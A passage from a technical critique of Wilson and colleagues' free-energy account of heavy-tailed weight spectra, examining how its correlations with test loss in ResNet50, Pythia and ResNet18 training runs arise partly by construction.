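| 1 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.61 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 1.57 |

The Marchenko–Pastur limit, which has no heavy tail, gives the lowest value. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why trained networks don't reach that limit. Random starting weights have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, but they generally can't fit a complex training set, and the formula holds only for networks that fit their data. Among those networks, the free energy favours spectra as close to Marchenko–Pastur as possible.

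This reverses the usual reading of HT-SR. A heavy tail is now an undesirable effect of fitting the data, and the best network is the one that fits the data with the lightest tail. The two views could still agree on some comparisons. An undertrained layer with a nearly random spectrum would do badly because it has not fitted the data, and an extremely heavy-tailed layer would do badly because it has moved further from randomness than it needed to. But the theory doesn't give the exponent that best balances these two problems, so it doesn't explain why α should be close to 2.

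### Following a network through training

Wilson and colleagues also followed ResNet50 through 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The free energy correlated with the test loss at 0.93 and 0.98, and the loss was lowest when h reached its optimal value. They conclude that h measures underfitting and overfitting.

The fixed q for these curves was taken from the epoch with the lowest test error, so the result depends on test data. The minima also coincide by construction, because the optimal h is the one at which the mean eigenvalue equals 1/q, and q was chosen so that this happens at the best epoch. In these runs h fell during training while κ hardly changed. Any quantity that drifts steadily like this would give a free energy that falls until the chosen epoch and rises afterwards, much like a test loss that improves and then worsens.

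In Pythia, unlike in ResNet50, the free energy tracks the test loss whether one fixes q or recalculates it at every epoch. With q fixed, its correlation with test loss was 0.99 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.97 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The precision is less of a concern here, but two quantities that both fall during training will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. In these models, κ rose as the test loss fell. Because h stayed close to its optimum, the last layer's eigenvalues became less spread out relative to their mean, so its tail got lighter as the models improved.

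Wilson and colleagues motivate the link for deeper layers but don't derive it, and it is less consistent there. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the correlation was above 0.9 for every weight matrix. But in the largest Pythia model, most of the matrices that compute attention queries and keys had strong correlations with the wrong sign.

They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn that would carry over to new images. The HTMP curve still fitted the weights very well, and the free energy of a convolutional layer, with q fixed at 4.72, had a correlation of 0.82 with test loss.
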